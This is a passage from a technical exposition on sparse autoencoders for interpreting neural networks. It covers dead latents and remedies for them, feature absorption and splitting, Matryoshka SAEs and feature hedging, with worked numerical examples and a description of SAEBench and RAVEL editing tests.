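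A mixed latent can make a neuron appear to have a function it does not have. Suppose that neuron 1 responds only to A and neuron 2 only to B. The mixed latent (0.6, 0.8) fires on B and has a large entry for neuron 1, so neuron 1 seems to be involved in B as well. When B occurs alone, the latent fires at 0.8 and contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the reconstruction of neuron 1, whose real activation is 0. Comparing the reconstruction with the neuron's activation on samples where only B occurs would reveal the error.

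### What the theorems prove

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a training method called bias adaptation can recover every true feature. The method adjusts the constant in each latent's encoder during training so that the latent fires rarely but does not stop firing. The proof assumes that each activation is a sum of a limited number of features with non-negative strengths, and it allows more features than dimensions. It needs other conditions too, partly because the same data can sometimes be split into features in more than one way.

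The theorem concerns what training reaches, which is more useful than a proof that a good solution exists. But it applies only to data that meets its assumptions, and nobody can check whether a language model's activations do. Chen and colleagues also developed a more elaborate version of the method and tested it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It did well on reconstruction, sparsity and the consistency of its latents, but the true features of these models are unknown, so the results cannot confirm that the method recovered them.

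Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion under a stricter definition of recovery, which requires the SAE to find the features' directions and reproduce the strength of every feature on every sample. They analyze a simplified SAE with no constant terms or sparsity penalty, and with the same weights for encoder and decoder. The true features are independent and equally common, and those that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

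Under these assumptions, an SAE with the true directions as its decoder vectors has the lowest possible reconstruction error. Its recovery would be perfect by the cosine measure, but its latents can still fire at the wrong strengths. In one example, feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. The three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Features 2 and 3 largely cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2), and the latents fire at 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2, the strongest, now appears weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 appears to be absent.

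Cui and colleagues show that these errors vanish as the features become so sparse that almost no sample contains more than one. This result requires that no two feature directions overlap positively, which is a looser condition than requiring them to form polygons. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as there are features, the correct solution is the only optimal one.

They conclude that full recovery is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity, but their example supports a narrower reading. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation as strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Nothing that receives only this layer's activations could distinguish the two cases, whether it is an analysis method or a later part of the model. The information is missing from the data, so the SAE is not at fault. How often such cancellation happens in a language model depends on how its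 features share dimensions, which the theorem assumes rather than measures.

### When the latents show only one function for a neuron

Given these results, researchers who search an SAE for a neuron's second function and find none can conclude that no second function makes up a large share of the neuron's activity, but they cannot rule out a rare one. Suppose that a neuron fires equally strongly on two features, one present in 3% of tokens and the other in one token in 100,000. The second accounts for about one in 3,000 of the neuron's firings, so an SAE could miss it completely and still reconstruct the neuron almost perfectly on average.

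Even the conclusion about common functions depends on each latent representing a single feature. BatchTopK explained two thirds of the variance with latents that matched almost none of the true features. A single latent that accounts for a neuron's activity may therefore respond to both of the neuron's functions, and the latent's strongest examples alone might not reveal this.

Researchers could search more directly by listing the tokens on which the neuron fires much more strongly than the SAE's reconstruction predicts. If many of those tokens share a subject, the neuron may have a function that the latents do not cover. Switching the neuron off on such text would test whether the model relies on it there.

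## Latents that never fire

An SAE can also miss one of a neuron's functions because many of the SAE's latents never fire. Researchers call these latents dead. They count toward the SAE's width but add nothing to the reconstruction of any token. In at least one of the largest SAEs, most latents were dead.

### How long a latent must stay silent

No finite sample can show that a latent will never fire, so researchers count a latent as dead if it does not fire within a chosen window of text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used 10 million tokens. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 new ones afterwards. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100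 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral, another language model.

The choice matters most for latents that fire rarely. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability p, the chance that it stays silent for N tokens is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If firings were independent, a latent that fires on one token in a million would have a 90% chance of looking dead over 100,000 tokens, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance over 10 million. In practice firings cluster, because a document on a rare subject tends to mention it repeatedly, so long gaps between firings are more common than these figures imply.

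Simon and colleagues found that the number of dead latents leveled off after about 100,000 examples, so their short window probably did little harm. But their SAEs usually had 8,192 latents with 64 active at a time, so the average latent fired on about 0.8% of examples. Gao and colleagues trained some SAEs with 2 million latents and only 32 active on each token. If all 2 million were in use, the average one would fire about once in 60,000 tokens and would have a one-in-five chance of not firing in 100,000 tokens. A window that suits a narrow SAE can therefore greatly overstate the number of dead latents in a wide one.

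### Why dead latents stay dead

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. A silent latent has no gradient. Let zᵢ be the latent's value before the ReLU, known as its pre-activation:

1. On some token, zᵢ is below zero, so the latent's activation fᵢ is 0.
2. A tiny change to the encoder vector leaves zᵢ below zero. The activation, the reconstruction and the loss all stay the same, so the encoder vector has a gradient of zero.
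3. A change to the decoder vector makes no difference either, because the SAE multiplies that vector by fᵢ, which is 0.
4. If this happens on every token, training never changes either vector.

Every latent goes through the first three steps on most tokens. A live latent also fires on some tokens, and it learns from those.

In a TopK SAE, a latent can die even if its pre-activation is positive. If it never ranks among the k strongest latents on any token, the SAE always sets it to zero, so it gets no gradient.

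Latents that start out alive can die during training. The L1 penalty pushes down every active latent, so one that improves the reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty gets weaker until it stops firing. After that, the penalty no longer affects it, but the reconstruction error can't bring it back. Simon and colleagues found that high learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can both kill latents.

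A dead latent can still revive if other parts of the SAE change. All latents share the constant b, which the encoder subtracts from its input, so a change in b shifts every pre-activation. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also enter the top k because the latents above it weaken.

### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. They periodically looked for latents that had not fired for many training steps and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. A reset latent fires on at least some of these inputs, so it has a gradient again. They found that resampling let an SAE of a given width represent more features.

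Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used two other remedies for their TopK SAEs. One was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder and decoder vectors initially pointed the same way, and then let training change them separately. They do not explain why this helps. A plausible reason is that when the two vectors match, a latent fires on inputs that already point partly in its decoder direction, so its contribution tends to reduce the error. If the vectors were unrelated, the latent would often add a direction that the input does not contain, and training would push its activation down.

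Their other remedy, the auxiliary loss, gives dead latents a separate task. Let e be the error that the live latents leave:

e = x − x̂

The SAE takes the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them alone to reconstruct this error. If D is the set of these latents, their reconstruction is

ê = Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents i in D

and the full training loss becomes

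‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. This adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

Suppose the live latents leave an error of (0, 1), and D contains a single dead latent with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and a pre-activation of 0.1. Its reconstruction of the error is (0.06, 0.08), roughly the right direction but far too small. The auxiliary loss falls as zᵢ rises toward 0.8, so training adjusts the encoder vector to give a higher pre-activation on similar inputs. After enough steps, the latent may rank among the k strongest and take part in the ordinary reconstruction. For their Matryoshka SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hold the error e fixed when computing the auxiliary loss, so that this loss does not affect the ordinary reconstruction.

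Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in an SAE with 2 million latents trained on GPT-2 small without any remedy. Most of the improvement came from combining the auxiliary loss with the transposed start. With both, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. They contrast this with Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only about 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The two SAEs differ in design, model and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the remedies. On GPT-2, Gao and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, which they resampled four times during training, had no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs.

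The remedies work less well when very few latents may fire at once. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applied TopK SAEs with the auxiliary loss to a weather-forecasting network. The sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially the wide ones, and some never revived them all.

The auxiliary loss can also fail for latents whose pre-activations are negative. If the software passes zᵢ through a ReLU before calculating ê, these latents contribute nothing to ê and again have no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) therefore replaces this ReLU with a leaky version, which leaves positive values unchanged but gives negative ones a gradient. The ordinary encoder keeps its usual activation function.

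### Latents that are dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues found that the activations an SAE is trained on can cause most of its dead latents. They trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on models for language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the rate fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

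In the layers with many dead latents, a few coordinates have large values that barely change from one input to the next. Suppose one coordinate is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent's encoder vector has length 1 and an entry of −0.01 for the large coordinate, that coordinate contributes −10 to the latent's pre-activation. The combined contribution of the other coordinates has a standard deviation of about 1, so it almost never raises the total above zero. If the entry were +0.01 instead, the latent would fire on nearly every input.

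In general, if μ is the average activation vector and wᵢ the latent's encoder vector, the pre-activation at the start of training is

zᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on what the input contains. Simon and colleagues compare their typical sizes with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Because encoder vectors start in random directions, the fixed part differs from latent to latent roughly along a bell curve, with a spread γ times that of the varying part. In 100,000 examples, the largest value of the varying part is typically about 4.26 standard deviations above its mean. A latent whose fixed part is further below zero than that never fires. The expected share of such latents is

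Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to rank among the k strongest at least once, which is harder. For large γ, the share that never does so is approximately Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t is the value that only a share k/n of a standard bell curve exceeds, and n is the SAE's width. For 8,192 latents with k = 64, t is about 2.42, and the formulas give:

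| γ | Latents never above zero | Latents never among the 64 strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Far larger | 50% | 99.2% |

AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its latents were indeed dead at the start. ESM3 has a γ of about 8 in a middle layer, and 83% of the latents there were dead, fewer than the formula predicts. One reason for such errors is that real activations reach extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts, and these can make a latent fire.

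Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that never reached the top k, and of 0.82 with the share that never rose above zero. These combinations come from only 19 models, and layers of the same model are likely to be similar, so there are effectively fewer than 454 independent cases. Experiments gave stronger evidence, because raising γ on artificial data always increased the number of dead latents. When the researchers initialized b at the center of the activations, which removes their fixed part, the share of dead latents at the start fell to almost zero on ESM3 and below 5% on AlphaFold3.

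Training revives some of these latents, but how quickly depends on why they don't fire. In artificial data with a γ of 20, latents that had merely failed to reach the top k revived within about 200,000 steps, as the stronger latents shrank. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations revived only as b moved toward μ, and stayed dead when the researchers froze b. After 2 million steps, b had covered about 90% of the distance to μ at a γ of 20, but only 50–70% at a γ of 30 or more, where 75–90% of latents were still dead.

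The auxiliary loss did not speed this up because the version used here had a ReLU. But as the strongest latents shrink, some fall below zero and become dead, and the auxiliary loss prevents many of these new deaths.

Centering b does not always prevent dead latents. In the genome model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components (the directions of greatest variation) account for 99% of the variance. The latents aligned with these directions always rank highest, and 58% of latents were still dead after training with a centered b. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions removed the problem.

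This account explains few of the dead latents in the best-known language-model SAEs. Gao and colleagues already started b near the center of the data, yet up to 90% of their latents on GPT-2 died when they left out their other remedies. Their SAEs were hundreds of times wider than the ones Simon and colleagues trained on the same model, and half as many latents could fire at once, so most latents had far fewer chances to learn.

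Simon and colleagues also studied residual streams and other models' hidden states rather than MLP neurons. For ReLU neurons, γ is probably small. If a neuron fires on a share p of tokens, its mean is at most √(p/(1 − p)) times its standard deviation. If every neuron is silent on at least half of tokens, γ cannot exceed 1, and the formula predicts that almost no latents start with permanently negative pre-activations. In the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, 54% of activations were zero on average. A few neurons that are nearly always active could still raise γ, and the bound does not apply to gated MLP layers, whose activations can be negative.

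### Latents that rarely fire

Some latents that researchers count as dead do fire occasionally. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had many apparently dead latents when L0 was only 15, even with the auxiliary loss. These latents still fired, but far less often than the window required.

Dead latents on this benchmark can't be detectors for very rare features, because the benchmark has none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that training had settled on a poor solution. In Matryoshka SAEs, the smallest nested set leaves a much larger error than the whole SAE does. Dead latents in that set should learn from the set's own error, but the standard auxiliary loss trains them on the whole SAE's error. Giving each nested set its own auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents without eliminating them.

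Nobody knows how rare a language model's rarest features are. A latent that fires once in 20 million tokens could be a failed latent or an accurate detector for an obscure subject. Under the simple formula, it would have a 61% chance of not firing in any given window of 10 million tokens. Resampling would then erase it, and the auxiliary loss would begin to adapt it to common errors. These remedies therefore increase the number of live latents partly by erasing or altering the rarest ones.

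### Latents that fire almost constantly

Other latents fire on a large share of all tokens, which also seems contrary to the purpose of an SAE. Sun and Stolfo (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these dense latents have real functions in the model. Some track a token's position, some mark its part of speech, and others influence which letters appear in the output or how uncertain the prediction is. When they removed the directions that dense latents cover and trained new SAEs, far fewer dense latents appeared, which suggests that dense latents reflect something in the residual stream and aren't just accidents of training.

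Many dense latents come in pairs with opposite decoder vectors. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why, using an idealized SAE that can choose its latents' activations freely. Suppose that a quantity takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often along one direction:

- If the SAE sets its constant to 1 and uses a single latent for the rest, the latent fires at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 2.
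- If it sets the constant to 3, one latent can represent the values above 3 and another those below. The total activity is then 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, an average of 1.2.

One latent or two can describe the quantity exactly, but the L1 penalty is lower with two. The constant that minimizes the penalty is the quantity's median, so neither latent fires more than half the time. This fits the dense latents that Sun and Stolfo found in Gemma 2, which fire on 10–50% of tokens. If the quantity is at its lowest value more than half the time, the median is that value, and one latent is enough.

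Sun and Stolfo found that the pairs disappear when latents can be negative, as this explanation predicts. Two opposite latents can therefore describe one quantity, which the SAE has to split because its latents cannot be negative. If both contribute to the same neuron, that is not evidence that the neuron has two functions.

Dorrell's analysis also shows that an SAE can have dead latents and still be optimal. He trained one with 30 latents on points that formed a cross in two dimensions. Only four latents fired, one for each arm, and the other 26 could not have lowered the loss. Language models seem to be far from this situation. Gao and colleagues found that dead latents made reconstruction substantially worse, and that reconstruction kept improving as SAEs got wider.

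### Dead latents and the neuron test

In the tests on artificial data, SAEs tended to miss rare features, and a single latent could cover several. Both problems are likely to be worse when few latents are alive, so such an SAE may miss a neuron's rare function or combine two functions in one latent. Simon and colleagues found some evidence of the second problem in ESM3, where centering b produced more latents that each responded to a coherent group of inputs.

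An SAE's stated width can also overstate how thoroughly researchers have searched for a neuron's functions. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents and a centered b captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no centering captured 73. In the sparser SAEs of *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, extra width had no measurable effect on reconstruction, possibly because so many latents were dead. If a wider SAE finds no further functions for a neuron, researchers should check whether it has more live latents than the narrower one.

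Dead latents can mislead in the opposite direction if researchers look only at decoder vectors. A dead latent's decoder vector still has length 1 and may have a large entry for the neuron, but the latent's contribution fᵢdᵢⱼ is zero on every token. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, only 12 of every 34 latents are alive. If live and dead latents there have similar entries, nearly two thirds of the latents that seem to involve a neuron never contribute to its reconstructed activity.

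The number of dead latents depends so heavily on training that it is not evidence for or against a neuron having several functions. In one layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with a centered b, although the layer's neurons were identical each time. Researchers who suspect that an SAE missed a function because of dead latents can train another with more live latents and check whether a new latent accounts for part of the neuron's activity.

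## Latents that split or absorb one another

A wider SAE may reveal functions of a neuron that a narrower one missed, but it also divides functions that the narrower one already found. Bricken and colleagues called this division feature splitting. They trained SAEs of several widths on the same 512 neurons, so any change in the latents came from the SAEs, not the neurons.

### From one base64 latent to many

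The SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same text. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third was harder to describe until the team noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces written in base64. The examples that activated it most strongly contained encoded ordinary text, while those for the other two did not. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more latents for base64.

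The split between letters and digits matches a difference in what the model predicts. Both latents promote nearly the same tokens, but the digit latent promotes further digits much less. This is probably because the tokenizer would have joined two neighboring digits into one token, so a single digit is unlikely to be followed by another.

Latents for technical writing divide in a similar way. In the narrowest SAE, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The SAE with 16,384 latents has one such latent for machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Some of the finer latents combine parts of several coarser ones, so the latents do not form a tree.

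Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A narrower SAE would then summarize each cluster with fewer, less specific latents. The exact width would therefore matter less, but only if a general latent either stays whole or splits into easily recognized parts.

### A latent with holes

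Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that general latents often do neither. They studied a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the residual stream at the new word's token and trained a logistic regression probe on it to recognize each letter. They used the probe as the reference for what the activations contain.

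Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from the public Gemma Scope collection. The team also trained SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. All of these SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, so their latents do not divide up neurons, but the SAEs are subject to the same training pressures as those trained on an MLP layer.

For each letter, the team chose the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. Usually one or two latents stood out, but no SAE's letter latents classified words as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were usually correct when they fired but missed many words. In those with a high L0, they missed fewer words but also fired on wrong ones.

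Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a detector for words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

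To find out whether the model used that contribution, the team set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the difference between the correct letter's logit and the average logit of the other 25 letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the part of its decoder vector that lies along the probe direction before setting the latent to zero. The "short" latent therefore also supplies the information that the word begins with S, which is not apparent from the text that activates it. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

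### Measuring absorption

The team turned this case into a score in four steps:

1. They identified the letter's main latents by adding latents to a sparse probe for as long as each one raised its F1 by more than 0.03. For L in one SAE, this gave two latents, one for lowercase and one for uppercase.
2. They collected the words that the full probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent.
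3. On up to 200 of these words per letter, they estimated the effect of removing each active latent.
4. They counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect was larger than the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe correctly recognized as starting with that letter. Step 1 keeps harmless splitting out of the count, so the rate is zero if an uppercase latent and a lowercase latent together cover every L word.

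Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs but showed no clear pattern across layers. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used the same approach and measured a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

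The original score undercounts absorption because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the letter together or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, so changes at the word itself have little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the intervention with a calculation that counts full absorption when all the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. This score works at any layer, and the paper extends it from letters to families of concepts, but the score gives no evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction.

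### Why the loss rewards a hole

Suppose that a general feature G is present on 10% of tokens, and that a specific feature S is present on 1%, always together with G. The two directions are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1. An SAE with two latents can represent them in either of these ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| The general latent fires on | 10% of tokens | 9% of tokens |
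| The specific latent fires on | 1% of tokens | 1% of tokens |
| The specific latent adds | S | G + S |
| Active latents per token | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The encoder can easily keep the general latent from firing when the specific feature is also present. If the general latent's encoder vector is G − S, the latent's value is 1 when only G is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are. The specific latent then has to supply both directions when both are present.

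The L1 penalty also falls, but by less. A latent whose decoder vector has length 1 and points along G + S has to fire at 1.41 to reproduce both features, so the average penalty drops from 0.11 to about 0.104. Chanin and colleagues prove for a simplified SAE that the sparsity penalty keeps falling as the specific latent's decoder vector includes more of the general direction, while the reconstruction stays perfect.

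Absorption can occur even when an SAE has no spare latents. In one experiment on artificial data, an SAE with four latents was trained on four features at right angles to one another. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. This is consistent with the theorem by Cui and colleagues that the correct solution can be the only optimal one, because the theorem assumes independent features.

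Absorption can occur even when the specific feature does not always imply the general one. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, with the general latent firing at 0.67 instead of about 1 when both features were present. BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, also absorbed features.

A very strong sparsity penalty can have the opposite effect and replace the specific latents with a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate where this happens for a loss that charges λ for every active latent. Suppose that k specific features of one family are present, and that each differs from the family's shared direction by a part of size α. Using k specific latents costs λk. Using one shared latent costs λ, plus a squared error of α² for each feature. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

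λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three features with α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. The predicted boundary was within 15% of the actual switch in all 30 of their artificial settings. They also call this outcome absorption, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones. The same data can therefore produce one latent or several, depending on how heavily the loss weights sparsity.

### Latents from SAEs of different widths

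Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether widening an SAE brings it closer to canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of units that can't be divided into smaller ones. They compared eight SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two SAEs from Gemma Scope, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

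Their first method, stitching, adds latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the narrower SAE already represented that information and the new latent duplicates it, so the researchers replace the old counterparts with the new latent. They sort latents into these two groups by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.

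Both groups were large. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. When one of these, which fires on "make sure", was active, the narrower SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the wider one. Narrow SAEs therefore miss some things altogether. Other latents in the wider SAEs resembled several latents in a narrower one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". With three colors and three shapes, six separate latents can describe every combination with two active at a time, while nine combined latents can do so with only one active.

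For their second method, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each vector. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

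Absorption would produce the "capital E" part, since a latent for one name can take over the direction for its first letter. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so these parts leave much of the average latent unexplained. The meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse combinations, and splitting a decoder vector into parts does not show that the model builds "Einstein" from them. The stitching results are stronger evidence that no width tested gives a complete and stable list of units. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a width that suits the task.

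### What Matryoshka SAEs repair

Matryoshka SAEs remove much of the incentive for absorption by requiring each nested set of latents to reconstruct the activation on its own. In the example with G and S, suppose the smallest set contains only the general latent. If that latent fires whenever G is present, the set misses only S, and its average squared error is 0.01. If the latent is silent when S is present, the set misses both features on those tokens, and its error doubles to 0.02. The silent latent therefore increases the loss, which it would not do in an ordinary SAE.

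Bussmann and colleagues first showed the difference on a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name and also a general one that still fired on both.

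They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training with five nested sets took about 50% longer. Reconstruction was slightly worse, but this did little harm to the model's predictions at higher L0. Language models could explain the latents about as well as those of BatchTopK SAEs. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

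Having too few latents also causes a less visible problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that it makes an SAE mix related features together, much as too low an L0 does. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two features at right angles. The first was present in 25% of samples, and the second occurred only in a fifth of those samples. The latent learned the first feature plus a component of the second about a quarter as large.

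The reconstruction error explains that ratio. Ignoring constant terms, a latent that points exactly along the first feature has an average squared error of 0.050, because it misses the second feature in 5% of samples. A latent along (0.97, 0.23) has an error of only 0.038. Raising the sparsity penalty therefore does not help in this case. Unlike absorption, hedging needs only a correlation between features, and it gets worse as SAEs get narrower.

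To measure hedging in language-model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained pieces of the features that the new latents learned, the old latents' decoder vectors should move along the new latents' directions. They moved more along those directions than along random ones. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at every width up to 65,536.

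The inner sets of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Weighting the nested sets differently in the loss can balance hedging against absorption but does not eliminate either. Matryoshka SAEs may still be worth using, since they gave the best detectors of true features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, where many features form hierarchies.

### Counting a neuron's functions

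Suppose that one of the 512 neurons in the one-layer model fires on base64 and on Korean text. An SAE with one latent for each would show two functions. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, base64 alone could account for three, and in a wider one for many more, even though the neuron is the same. At every width, some of the neuron's activity comes from base64 latents and some from a Korean one, and these subjects are unrelated. The SAE test can therefore show that a neuron has several functions, but not how many.

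Researchers could group similar latents and count the groups, but the count would depend on the similarity threshold. Leask and colleagues set theirs after looking at the data, at a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. Finer latents that combine several coarse ones would also belong to more than one group.

Absorption can also make a neuron appear to have a function it lacks. For example, a neuron might respond only to words beginning with R, while the SAE has absorbed this property into a latent for rugby. On the word "rugby", the general latent for words beginning with R does not activate, and the rugby latent accounts for all of the neuron's activation. The neuron then seems to have one function for spelling and another for sport. Removing the first-letter direction from the rugby latent, as in the experiment on "short", would reveal the mistake, but only if the researcher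 already suspected that spelling was involved.

Broad and narrow descriptions of a neuron can both be right, so a count that changes with width is not necessarily wrong. A neuron that detects digits in base64 also detects some base64. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by treating a concept as a set of inputs. Sets can overlap or contain one another, so a latent for a broad concept does not conflict with a latent for part of it. On this view, whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on which concepts people compare it with. Neuron 489, for example, has one function if those concepts include "not English", and many if they include only individual languages.

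If this reply applied to any set of inputs, every neuron would have exactly one function, since even "academic citations or Korean text" is a set. We need a further standard for which sets count as one function, such as whether later parts of the model treat all the members alike.

The reply also works better for splitting than for absorption. If a latent fires on words beginning with S, except for "short" and an unpredictable list of others, its natural label is false for some words, and it is not just a broader or narrower detector of the same property. This matters when researchers use the latent. In the first-letter study, the team tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, this changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others, as expected if other latents had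 absorbed the letter in the unaffected words.

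## Random controls and repeated training

In the first-letter study, researchers judged latents partly by using them to change the model's answers. Such editing tests are now standard for SAEs, alongside explanation scores and probes. Researchers often treat high scores as evidence that an SAE has found features the model uses, but the scores don't support that conclusion if an SAE with random parts scores just as well, or if a second training run produces different latents that score just as well.

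### SAEBench and the RAVEL editing test

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, is the standard set of tests for SAEs. It measures recovered loss, absorption, explanation scores and the accuracy of probes that use very few latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, also describe its four intervention tests, in which researchers change some latents and observe the effect:

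- **Spurious correlation removal:** removing a few latents should stop a classifier from relying on a misleading pattern without harming its intended use.
- **Targeted probe perturbation:** removing the latents for one class should affect that class and leave the others alone.
- **Unlearning:** suppressing the latents for a subject should remove the model's knowledge of it and little else.
- **RAVEL:** an edit should change one attribute of a thing, such as a city's country, and preserve its other attributes.

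Korznikov and colleagues illustrate RAVEL with an edit that moves Paris to Japan:

1. The SAE encodes the model's activations on "Paris" and on "Tokyo".
2. A mask, which the researchers train for this purpose, selects some of the latents. These take their values from "Tokyo", and the others keep their values from "Paris".
3. The decoder turns the mixed values into an activation vector, which replaces the original one for "Paris".
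4. The model completes sentences about Paris. It should now place the city in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

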